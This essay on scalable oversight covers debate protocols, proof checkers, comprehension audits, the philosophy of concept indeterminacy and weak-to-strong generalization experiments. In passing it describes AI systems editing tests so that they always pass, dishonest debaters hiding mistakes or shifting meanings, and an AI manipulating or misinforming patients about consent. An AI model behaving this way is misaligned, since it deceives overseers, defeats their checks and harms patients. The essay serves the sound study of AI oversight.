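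A good critic can help an overseer detect faults that she would miss on her own but recognise once they were shown to her. This could help a great deal with omissions, which people often miss but easily understand once they are pointed out. A critic helps less when the overseer wouldn't recognise the fault even after being shown it. If a critic told the owner of the diamond that a robber had exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows, she would have only the critic's word for it.

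A debater could also change what a word means halfway through an argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found this when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy for AI debaters is *cross-examination*. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. Its opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

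For example, an AI might say that a patient consented to an operation. Its opponent could ask the saved copy whether a "yes" would count as consent if the AI had worded its request to get that answer. If the copy says no, the AI can't later cite the signed form as proof of consent. If it says yes, the judge learns that the AI counts agreement obtained this way as consent. Cross-examination should work well against a debater that shifts its meaning during the debate, but one that reinterpreted the concept long before would answer consistently, so its opponent would have to think of a question that revealed how its meaning differs from the judge's.

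### A mistake that nobody can find

The same experiments revealed a more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that both sides know it contains a mistake, but neither knows where the mistake is.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are far harder to find. A dishonest debater who says that the number is prime can split the claim in two: it has no factors below some number X, and none above X. One of these must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. Whichever part she disputes, her opponent can split it again, and she will almost certainly end up disputing a narrow claim that is true.

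A judge might learn to distrust this argument, because searching for factors looks different from running a test. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could start from an answer and add a supporting claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After ten such claims for a wrong answer, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in a thousand, but neither the debater nor anyone else knows which are false. An honest debater with a long and correct argument looks much the same to the judge. In both cases, one side says that every step is sound and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere.

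This is partly a problem about concepts. An expert can be justifiably confident of a conclusion without being able to write out an argument that a lay person could check, because her reasoning uses concepts the lay person lacks. Without those concepts, the argument may become enormously long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI, that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be too long to produce in a form people can judge. An honest AI might then be unable to find the mistakes in its own translation of the argument. As an AI's ontology moved further from ours, more of its honest arguments would presumably be too long to produce in a form we can judge.

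### Putting odds on every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can check one. The prover earns points for being right about the direction of the error, and more if the error is large.

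To see why this helps, imagine that a dishonest prover splits its argument into ten claims, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. He can also say that exactly one of them is false, so he doesn't have to accept the conclusion. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, the estimate was off by 0.1 and the prover gains that much. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

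0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing on average from a mistake that it can't locate. If it could locate the mistake, an estimator of similar ability could too, and would lower the estimate for that claim. The main theorem is that an estimator who uses somewhat more computation than the prover can always find estimates good enough to keep a dishonest prover's winnings low on average.

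An honest prover must meet two conditions. It must know the answer to every claim it might have to defend, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem. The table applies the corrected definition to three arguments.

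| Argument | What it takes to overturn it | ρ | Greatest chance that the conclusion changes if each part has a 0.1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies show that a drug works, so most do | A quarter of the favourable studies are wrong | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50 of 99 studies show that it works, so most do | Any one favourable study is wrong | 50 | 5% |
| A proof has 1,000 steps and needs all of them | Any one step is wrong | 1,000 | 100% |

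*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules for the same class of problems. One debater states which parts of its argument are true. The other may win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or may pick a part at random to dispute. In the drug example, if most studies do not really show that the drug works, at least a quarter of those listed as favourable must be listed falsely, so a random pick from that list has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. If disputes go five levels deep, the chance falls to about one in a thousand, so the debaters must repeat the process a few thousand times to be fairly sure of finding a lie. That is still far less work than checking everything, since five levels of 99 studies would contain more than nine billion items. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially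 better if they treat human judgement as a *black box*, asking people for verdicts and assuming nothing about how they reach them.

Prover-estimator debate rejects arguments that are not stable. Stability seems a reasonable demand when somebody claims that a drug does harm, because many separate signs can support the claim. It is much harder to achieve when somebody claims that nothing went wrong. To show that a patient consented freely, an honest AI might have to show that none of the 2,000 sentences it spoke to her was manipulative, and a single exception could overturn the conclusion. Rejecting unstable arguments is safe, but the judge would reject many honest reports along with the dishonest ones.

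The theory also assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for how the answers to small questions determine the answer to the large one. Much of the meaning of a concept like harm is in that rule. If a hospital's rule adds up only pain, injury and days off work, the hospital will miss humiliation, however well the debaters argue about each part.

### When the judge is also a model

People can't judge every debate, so developers will want AI judges. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe using each generation of a model to judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed. This would be a form of nested oversight in which people check only the first model.

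Small changes in a concept could add up along a chain of successor models. If each model agreed with the one before it about what is harmful in 99% of cases, the last of twenty successors might agree with the first model in only 80%. Some of the changes would cancel out if they were random, but this would be less likely if each model simplified its concept in the same direction, as Ngo expects of systems that turn their old values into special cases of broader ones.

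Debate would not prevent this, because a critic appeals to whatever the judge recognises. Mentioning humiliation helps it persuade a human judge, but not a model that no longer counts humiliation as a harm, and training with that model as the judge would teach the critic to talk about something else. Developers could reduce the risk by comparing every generation with the same set of human verdicts, though this would protect the concept only in cases that people could judge themselves.

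Adding more AI judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, told some of them the truth about a subject and others a falsehood, and let them discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed models from several companies, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A mixed panel might therefore notice a change in a concept that affected only one company's models. But these companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so some changes could affect them all.

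### Proofs that nobody has followed

Checking results avoids the need to trust a chain of assistants, and it has worked best in mathematics. A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It is much simpler than the AI that finds the proof, and it applies the same test whoever wrote the proof. AI systems now do original mathematical research. If one writes a million-line proof that no mathematician can follow, a checker can still establish that the proof is valid, so the capability gap doesn't matter for this purpose.

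People still have to read the statement of the theorem and make sure it says what they meant. Consider this version of the twin prime conjecture, the claim that pairs of primes two apart, such as 101 and 103, never run out:

For every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with (p − q)² ≤ 4.

On paper, this is correct. But in Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 101 − 211 is 0. If someone entered the statement using natural numbers, an AI could prove it by choosing any two large primes and putting the smaller one first. The checker would correctly accept the proof, because the statement as entered is true, but that statement isn't the twin prime conjecture.

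A mathematician who knows Lean would probably spot the error, and a suspiciously short proof would give her a reason to look. She can check the one-line statement without following the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. She can also read the file's definition of "prime" and test it on familiar cases. An AI can't quietly reinterpret that definition, because the checker uses the written version, which anyone can compare with an earlier copy.

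Checks on other kinds of work are usually less complete. Li and colleagues note that AI systems being trained on programming tasks have sometimes edited the tests so that the tests always pass. A hospital could formally define consent as requiring, for example, that the patient is an adult, has heard about five listed risks and signed the form a day in advance. A program could check these conditions in every case, and their meaning would never drift. But an AI could satisfy all of them and still phrase the question so that almost nobody refused, because the definition would leave out part of what people mean by consent.

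### Facts that leave no trace

Paul Christiano calls facts *inaccessible information* if an AI may know them but they have no consequences overseers can check. An AI that predicts what Alice will say can learn from what she does say. It may also represent what she is thinking, but no later event shows directly whether it has described her thoughts correctly. Similarly, a customer can check the balance on her bank statement much more easily than whether the money is really there. An AI might still report inaccessible facts correctly if the easiest way for it to learn to report checkable facts also led it to report inaccessible ones, but overseers couldn't confirm that those reports were correct.

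A proof has no inaccessible part, because everything that makes it valid is on the page. Values are more mixed, as the table shows.

| Concept | What overseers can check | What may leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Whether a statement matches the records | Whether the AI believed it, or chose it to create a false impression |
| Harm | Injuries, deaths and complaints | A loss that the person never notices or no longer minds |
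| Consent | What the patient heard, said and signed | Whether she would have refused if the AI had explained things differently |

With more effort, overseers could check some of the facts in the last column. For example, a hospital could randomly give each patient one of two explanations of an operation. If 90% agreed to the operation after one explanation and 50% after the other, the staff would know that the wording had a large effect. They still wouldn't know which patients it had swayed, or which explanation produced the answers that patients would stand by. People would also have to decide how much influence is compatible with consent.

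Debate doesn't uncover all of this information either. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning from what it knows from patterns learned across a lot of data. Debate checks the reasoning. An experienced nurse may be sure that a patient is frightened without being able to say why, and an AI could have many thousands of such intuitions. Overseers can trust these intuitions if the intuitions have a good record on cases that people can check, but no such record exists for inaccessible facts.

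Overseers could judge AI systems only by what they can check. Christiano compares this to a company that bases every decision on easily measured numbers. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, such as its code quality and customer goodwill. An AI rewarded for low rates of injury and complaint might similarly sacrifice patients' less visible interests.

### Examining the people

AI assistance can also make overseers worse at their job if they stop trying to understand what they approve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by freeing researchers' time and providing better tools, or widen it by producing more work than people can review and taking away the practice that keeps their knowledge up to date.

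Human review already seems to be getting less thorough. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code changes in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on changes that showed signs of AI use as they had on code in early 2024, before AI agents were common. On other changes, the figure was 46%. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. If so, developers could reach a practical detection limit while the capability gap is still small.

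Their proposal, from October 2026, is to test the people. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a lab trains its models, and question those responsible for it. The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. It comes at short notice, and the researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them must be able to explain it. The auditors cover five areas:

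- how the system's parts fit together and why the team designed it that way
- how the software behaves
- how the team worked and made its decisions
- what the main findings are
- what the results mean, including any failures and oddities

The first three require deep understanding, and the last two require good familiarity.

A serious gap in an important area means failure. The lab must stop that research and hold back any release that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw systems already in use. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. The auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least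 one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits.

No lab has tried this yet, and the auditors would depend on companies that have reasons to want lenient auditors. But an unusual strength of the proposal is that it would stop work when people no longer understood it, without waiting for evidence that an AI had done something wrong. It might catch a team that let an AI write the guidelines for labelling harm and couldn't explain what they covered.

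The audits would not test whether anyone understands the model's own concepts. Bodkin and colleagues exclude models' inner workings and the root causes of their behaviour, because nobody in the industry could pass an examination on those. A team could get a top grade by describing exactly how it trained a medical AI to avoid harm, which data it used and how the AI performed in every test, without knowing what the AI now counts as harm.

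## Is there always a right answer for overseers to detect?

Overseers who ask whether a medical AI has kept their concept of harm assume that it either has or hasn't, even if they can't find out which. That assumption is often correct. An AI that stops counting humiliation as a harm has dropped something that people plainly include. But a very capable AI will also meet cases that nobody had in mind when they learned the word, and the old concept may not determine whether those cases count as harm. De Blanc's procedure for translating goals always returns some answer, which can hide that the old goal didn't determine one.

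### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this feature of concepts in 1945 and called it *open texture*. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, he points out that people define gold well enough to tell it from other metals and alloys, but tend to overlook the other ways in which they have left the concept undefined. If a metal passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, the definition would not settle whether to call it gold, because nobody has needed to decide. People could add a rule for this metal, but as Margalit summarises the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all.

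Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Rich" is vague, but we can make it precise by choosing a sum of money. With open texture, we can't foresee the next doubt, so we can't remove it in advance. The idea is also much milder than the doubts of Kripke's sceptic, because Waismann's account still counts wedding rings as gold, while the sceptic questions whether even "plus" has a settled meaning.

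Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were closed, with no room for such surprises. This is roughly true of a definition written into a proof checker. But mathematicians once disagreed about whether some odd solids, such as a block with a tunnel through it, were polyhedra, and they ended the argument by choosing a definition. A hospital that writes a formal definition of consent also closes the concept by making a choice that the ordinary concept had left open.

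*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. The difference matters here because an AI that understands more chemistry might find out whether the radiating metal is gold if there is already an answer we don't know, but not if our word "gold" has no settled application to that metal. The history of physics has a case that can help us tell these possibilities apart, because we know all the relevant facts and still can't say what a word meant.

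### What Newton meant by "mass"

For Newton, a body had a single mass. It stayed the same at any speed, and multiplying it by the body's velocity gave the body's momentum. In Einstein's special relativity, no quantity does both jobs. A body's *rest mass*, m, is the same at any speed. Its *relativistic mass*, M, gives the right momentum, but it increases with the body's speed v:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

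Here c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two masses are almost exactly equal. At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a ball with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of these two quantities Newton's word "mass" referred to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word partially referred to both and determinately to neither. The table shows what happens to some Newtonian statements on each reading.

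| Newtonian statement | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True |
| A body's mass is the same at any speed | True | False |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True |
| When two lumps of clay collide and stick, their total mass stays the same | False | True |
| Force always equals mass times acceleration | False | False |

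If two 1 kg lumps of clay met head-on, each at 60% of the speed of light, and somehow stuck together, they would form a single lump at rest. The total rest mass would rise from 2 kg to 2.5 kg, because the energy of the collision adds to it. The total relativistic mass would be 2.5 kg both before and after. The last statement fails even for relativistic mass, because a body that speeds up also gains relativistic mass, and that takes extra force.

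A Newtonian would have accepted all five statements. The second and third were both central to the theory, but no single reading makes both true. A translator who wants to preserve what Newton believed has to give up one of them, and Newton's own use of the word doesn't settle which. But the first statement is true and the last is false whichever reading she picks, so an indeterminate word can still have many determinate uses.

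In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives an example from before Newton, when people didn't distinguish mass from weight. Nearly everything they called "heavier" was on the surface of the Earth, where more mass means more weight. But a 3 kg rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1 kg rock on Earth and only about half the weight. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the old sense, though it would definitely be heavier if it had both more mass and more weight.

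Newton in effect discovered that "heavier" was indeterminate, and Einstein later discovered the same about "more massive". Field adds that future physicists may draw distinctions we have missed, so some of our own words may be indeterminate in ways we can't yet notice. An AI far ahead of its overseers would be in the position of those future physicists. It might see that "harm" could mean either of two things its overseers had never needed to tell apart.

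### Objections to indeterminacy

Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian Limit*, argues that "mass" never changed its reference, and that special relativity supports treating mass as a property a body has in every frame of reference. That fits how most physicists now talk. Vargas (2022), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observes that physics seems to have replaced relativistic mass with rest mass. Einstein came to avoid relativistic mass, although Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, disputes the usual English translation of the letter in which Einstein advised against it, and physicists have argued about the concept since. But present usage is poor evidence of what Newton meant, because if physicists had kept relativistic mass instead, somebody would probably now be arguing that Newton had meant that.

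Another objection concerns how many things a word could refer to. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, compares this to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 51, the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its reference through a large change of theory if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in conflicting ways but mean the same city. Reference becomes unstable only when the possible referents are so close together that a slight change of theory moves a word from one to the next. Norton argues that the standard examples of shifting reference, including mass, fail if the possible referents are sparse.

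This is a good reason not to expect indeterminacy everywhere, but it doesn't answer Field's example, which needs only two good candidates. It also suggests asking whether each of an AI's concepts has close alternatives. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about oaks, no other concept is very close to "oak". Harm seems to have more close alternatives. One version might include a loss that the person never notices and another might leave it out, yet the two would agree on nearly every case that anyone has discussed. A more capable AI could probably tell more of these versions apart, so it might find many close candidates where its overseers had seen only a few.

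Some philosophers reject indeterminacy altogether. Timothy Williamson's argument, applied to consent, is that the patient either consented or didn't, and whichever is true is a fact, even if nobody could ever know it. Field finds this unbelievable. He points out that scientists already distinguish questions with unknowable answers, such as some about the inside of a black hole, from questions with no answer, and he thinks the question of what "heavier" meant before Newton has no answer. He seems right about that example, since we know about both mass and weight and still have no reason to say the word meant one rather than the other.

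For overseers, the dispute changes what a bad outcome would be, but better detection wouldn't help on either view. If Williamson is right, an AI could be wrong about a borderline case of consent and nobody could ever discover it. If Field is right, there is nothing for the AI to be wrong about, but somebody still has to choose how to treat the patient.

The concept of honesty may have a similar gap, because an honest speaker says what she believes, and it may be indeterminate what counts as a belief. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) considers what would follow if human minds turned out to have no states with the internal structure that people assume beliefs have. There would be no beliefs if that structure is part of the definition of "belief", but if it isn't, there might still be beliefs that work differently from how we thought. Papineau agrees with the philosopher Stephen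 Stich that whether beliefs would exist in that case has no determinate answer. The same could happen with an AI whose internal states resembled beliefs in some ways and not in others. Even overseers who knew exactly how it worked might have to decide, rather than discover, whether it had said what it believed.

### If ants gave the orders

Nobody can give an example of an option that people can't conceive of, so it is hard to picture an AI confronting people with choices that their concepts don't fit. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem by putting humans in the AI's place and ants in ours. He imagines that ants have aligned humans with their interests, and writes short memoirs in the voices of the humans who serve them. By alignment he means that the humans do what the ants would want according to the ants'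 own concepts. He also assumes that the technical problem is solved, so the humans reliably follow whatever rule the ants have given them.

In one memoir, the rule gives the humans deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the anteaters beside the ant colonies, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. If the ants understood, they would think this worse than having no humans. But they have no concept of a farm, so they could not have foreseen the plan or understood an explanation of it afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about AI, in which people realise too late that the machine was obviously going to turn everything into paperclips.

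The ants might do better with a rule that allows only actions they can recognise. In another memoir, the humans may study whatever they like but may act only in ways that make sense to an ant, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. When a fungus spreads, the humans know how to make a drug against it, but the rule forbids this because no ant could understand what they were doing, and many colonies collapse.

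Conitzer then tries protecting only what matters most to the ants. The Ant Hill becomes a "sacred concept", which means that the humans may not alter the hills or move the ants into space, but may otherwise act as they see fit. They fill other planets with laboratories to guard the ants against new diseases, volcanoes and eventually the ageing of the sun. The ants are safe but don't know what a planet is. They might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but the rule doesn't allow it. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could cleanly separate what is sacred from what isn't. Open texture makes this harder. For example, it is unclear whether drying out the soil beneath a hill to keep the fungus away would count as altering the hill.

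In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The Council can't ask the ants, and Conitzer isn't sure that its question means anything, because ants that could understand the offer would have to be very different from real ants. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mainly on its own view of what was good for them.

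The ants would hate the farms if they could understand them, so there is a right answer that they can't reach. Their trouble with the Council is different, because there may be no right answer about travelling near the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment don't seem adequate for an AI that is to us as we are to ants, though they may be valuable for less extreme systems. He suspects that aligning such an AI really well would require solving some of the hardest problems in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent AI might find them without relying on our concepts. He doesn't think aligning such an AI is hopeless, and he hopes for solutions that are reasonably good, even if not perfect.

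He also has doubts about the analogy, because humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He may have overlooked a kind of alignment that avoids all these problems, and he allows that people might settle for some of the outcomes he describes. He also considers that AI might be smarter than people in every way, but by a small enough margin that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help.

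That possibility is more plausible for people than for ants because people can reason about their own concepts. A patient can say that she doesn't know whether something counts as consent, ask what depends on the answer, and change her mind after hearing an argument. She can also have views about how others should extend the concept, and can tell the hospital to ask her before it treats anything unfamiliar as her agreement, an instruction that covers situations she has never imagined.

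Conitzer finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending what people understand. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human learning, and he mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century. However, people don't always need that intuition to decide well. Hardly anyone can picture what happens inside an MRI scanner at the quantum level, yet patients decide sensibly whether to have a scan because they can understand what it will do for them. The ants are therefore probably too pessimistic a model. Still, being able to reason about a concept helps people only with cases that somebody explains in terms they can follow, and the patient's instruction works only if the AI recognises which situations are unfamiliar to her.

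### True values after the fact

People have changed their ontology many times and usually say that their deepest values survived unchanged. If they are right, they must have some skill at finding the correct extension of a concept, and an AI could perhaps learn it from them. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong thinks people have been less successful at this than they appear.

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use *model splintering* to mean that concepts valid in one world model break down in another. A goal that depended on those concepts may become invalid too, which they call *value splintering*. *Value extrapolation* is the task of extending the goal to the new model.

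Armstrong's simplest example is a machine that sorts objects. In training, every object is either a red cube or a blue egg. The supervisor's model records only colour, and she wants a count of the red objects. The machine's model also records shape. As in de Blanc's procedure, a new goal preserves the old one if both give the same value to corresponding situations, but here they have to match only in situations that come up in training. "Count red objects" and "count cubes" both pass, but they give different results for a blue cube. A goal has splintered when equally natural versions of it differ like this. Armstrong suggests that an AI should respond to such differences by becoming more cautious or asking for feedback.

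One reader wondered how this differs from *underspecification*, where many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. For the sorting machine there is little difference, since the supervisor could say that she meant red. The two differ more when people have no answer to give. Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Homer would probably have said that honour was one thing, but the concept has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and much else. Armstrong expects happiness to split in the same way. He thinks there is no answer to whether somebody without a continuous sense of identity could be happy, and that people will have to choose. He also thinks some answers are clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

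Armstrong's doubts about the human record come from cases like contraception. People once had a bundle of values that included having children and enjoying sex, and contraception let them enjoy sex without having children. Most people now see this as consistent with what earlier generations really valued. Some still disagree, and Armstrong thinks a survey taken before contraception would have produced very mixed answers. In his view, people keep part of the old bundle and afterwards call that part their true values. He accepts that they preserve something, and does not say that they only rationalise.

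A critic who debated this with Armstrong objected that the desires for sex and for children probably came from different kinds of past learning, so there was no single value for contraception to hijack. The critic also thought that people handle changes of ontology well, and that researchers should study how people learn over their lives to find out why. Armstrong agreed that people are quite good at it, but doubted that an ability formed by evolution and ordinary experience would carry over to a world with superintelligent AI.

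Relabelling can't explain every case. People who lose their faith often say they have lost something they valued, rather than claiming they never really cared about it. But Armstrong's account gives a reason to be careful about testing an AI by letting it extend a concept and seeing whether people are content with the result. They may well be content with whichever version survives. Their approval would be even weaker evidence if the AI had influenced which version that was.

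### Violations, extensions and open choices

Field's treatment of "mass" suggests a way to sort the changes overseers might miss. A reading of a concept is acceptable here if it agrees with the cases people have already settled. Some verdicts are wrong on every acceptable reading, just as "force always equals mass times acceleration" is false for both rest mass and relativistic mass. Other verdicts are right on some acceptable readings and wrong on others, and further thought may or may not lead people to prefer one reading.

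Suppose an AI knows that an operation could paralyse a patient, but tells her that it can't and records her "yes" as consent. This violates every acceptable reading of "consent", but overseers who know nothing about the risk will miss it. The violation is "undetected" in the ordinary sense that the overseers believe something false and would object if they learned the truth. Success rates in scalable oversight experiments measure failures of this kind. The anteater farms are a harder version, because the ants could never have understood the evidence.

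Now suppose the AI tells patients only the truth, but has learned which of several accurate explanations leaves them calmest and always uses that one. Its overseers have never considered whether this is compatible with consent. If asked, they might accept it, perhaps on the condition that the calmest explanation is as complete as the others. This is a borderline extension of their concept of consent. The overseers may have no false beliefs about any particular patient, so "undetected" here means that the AI extended their concept without their knowledge and they lost the chance to refuse. It may be hard to establish later what they would have said, because they will be used to the practice.

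A third patient has had a stroke, and an implant run by the AI now does part of her reasoning. She agrees to an operation that she would refuse with the implant switched off. If the implant is part of her mind, the decision is hers. If it is an outside influence, the AI has in effect given itself the consent it asked her for. People have hardly ever needed to separate a patient's own reasoning from a machine's, so their concept of consent may not settle which is true, even after everybody has heard all the facts and arguments. If it doesn't, there is no right answer for overseers to miss, and "undetected" can only mean that they don't know the AI has made a choice. Two AI systems could make opposite choices and have equal claims to have kept the concept. An experiment therefore couldn't meaningfully score overseers on telling which system had changed it, but could measure whether they noticed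 that there had been a choice to make.

Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More feedback can settle how to explain an operation, but it may never settle whose decision the implant makes. Overseers won't always know which situation they are in, and an AI could describe a clear violation as an open choice. For example, it might say that leaving humiliation out of "harm" is one of several reasonable readings. Overseers can reject that because people settled long ago that humiliation is a harm. In a subject they understand less well, they might have to rely on the AI to tell them which readings are acceptable.

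## What could keep a concept in place once nobody can check it?

Overseers might lose the ability to tell what an AI counts as harm even if the AI still means exactly what they mean by the word. A sailor whose radio breaks can no longer check his watch against a time signal, but that doesn't make the watch run slower. Past the detection limit, overseers can no longer correct the concept, but whether it drifts depends on what else holds it in place and whether anything pushes it to change.

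Lang and Forré's ambiguity result shows which weights feedback can't determine, but a concept could still stay in place if the system has the right weights for some other reason. Its training on easy cases may carry over to hard ones, or it may have an accurate model of what people mean. It might also consider what its overseers would accept, or other AI systems might correct it.

### From easy cases to hard ones

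A child who learns subtraction with small numbers can usually subtract larger ones that her teacher never set. Similarly, overseers who train an AI on the harms they can judge hope it will also judge correctly the harms they can't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of this hope at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a weak AI model in place of the human overseers and a strong one in place of a future AI.

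1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. It then labelled new cases and made some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

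If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover nothing. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student got larger |
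|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | The share rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | The share fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever above 20% | The share stayed low |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but they recovered least on the preference task, the one closest to learning what people value. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. This raised the share recovered on language questions to nearly 80%, though none of their methods worked on every task. On the preference task, when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it trained on more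 of the same feedback. The decline began before the student had gone through the training data once, because it had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

A student can beat its teacher because the two have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. The kind of mistake the teacher makes also matters because, according to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

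That is reassuring about careless slips, which follow no pattern that a student could easily learn, but worrying about mistakes people make consistently. If overseers always forget about humiliation, an AI can easily learn the concept "harm, except humiliation". Burns and colleagues expected future models to represent human behaviour clearly, which would make copying the overseer easier than it was for their students. They also pointed out that their students had read a great deal of human writing, so human-level answers were already there to draw out. Knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to draw out.

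Results since then have been mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied supervisors that have to label unfamiliar material. Their supervisors learned from ordinary photographs, then labelled photographs that the researchers had corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the cases are unfamiliar.

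Jeon and colleagues partly remedied this by using several supervisors. The student started on cases where all of them agreed, then learned how much weight to give each one. This beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar material, including a test where supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. But the method relies on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all overlook humiliation, the cases the student starts on will include ones they all got wrong.

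The most striking success came when AIs did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods for two small models and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chatbot preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the copies' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the human researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own preferences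 well enough.

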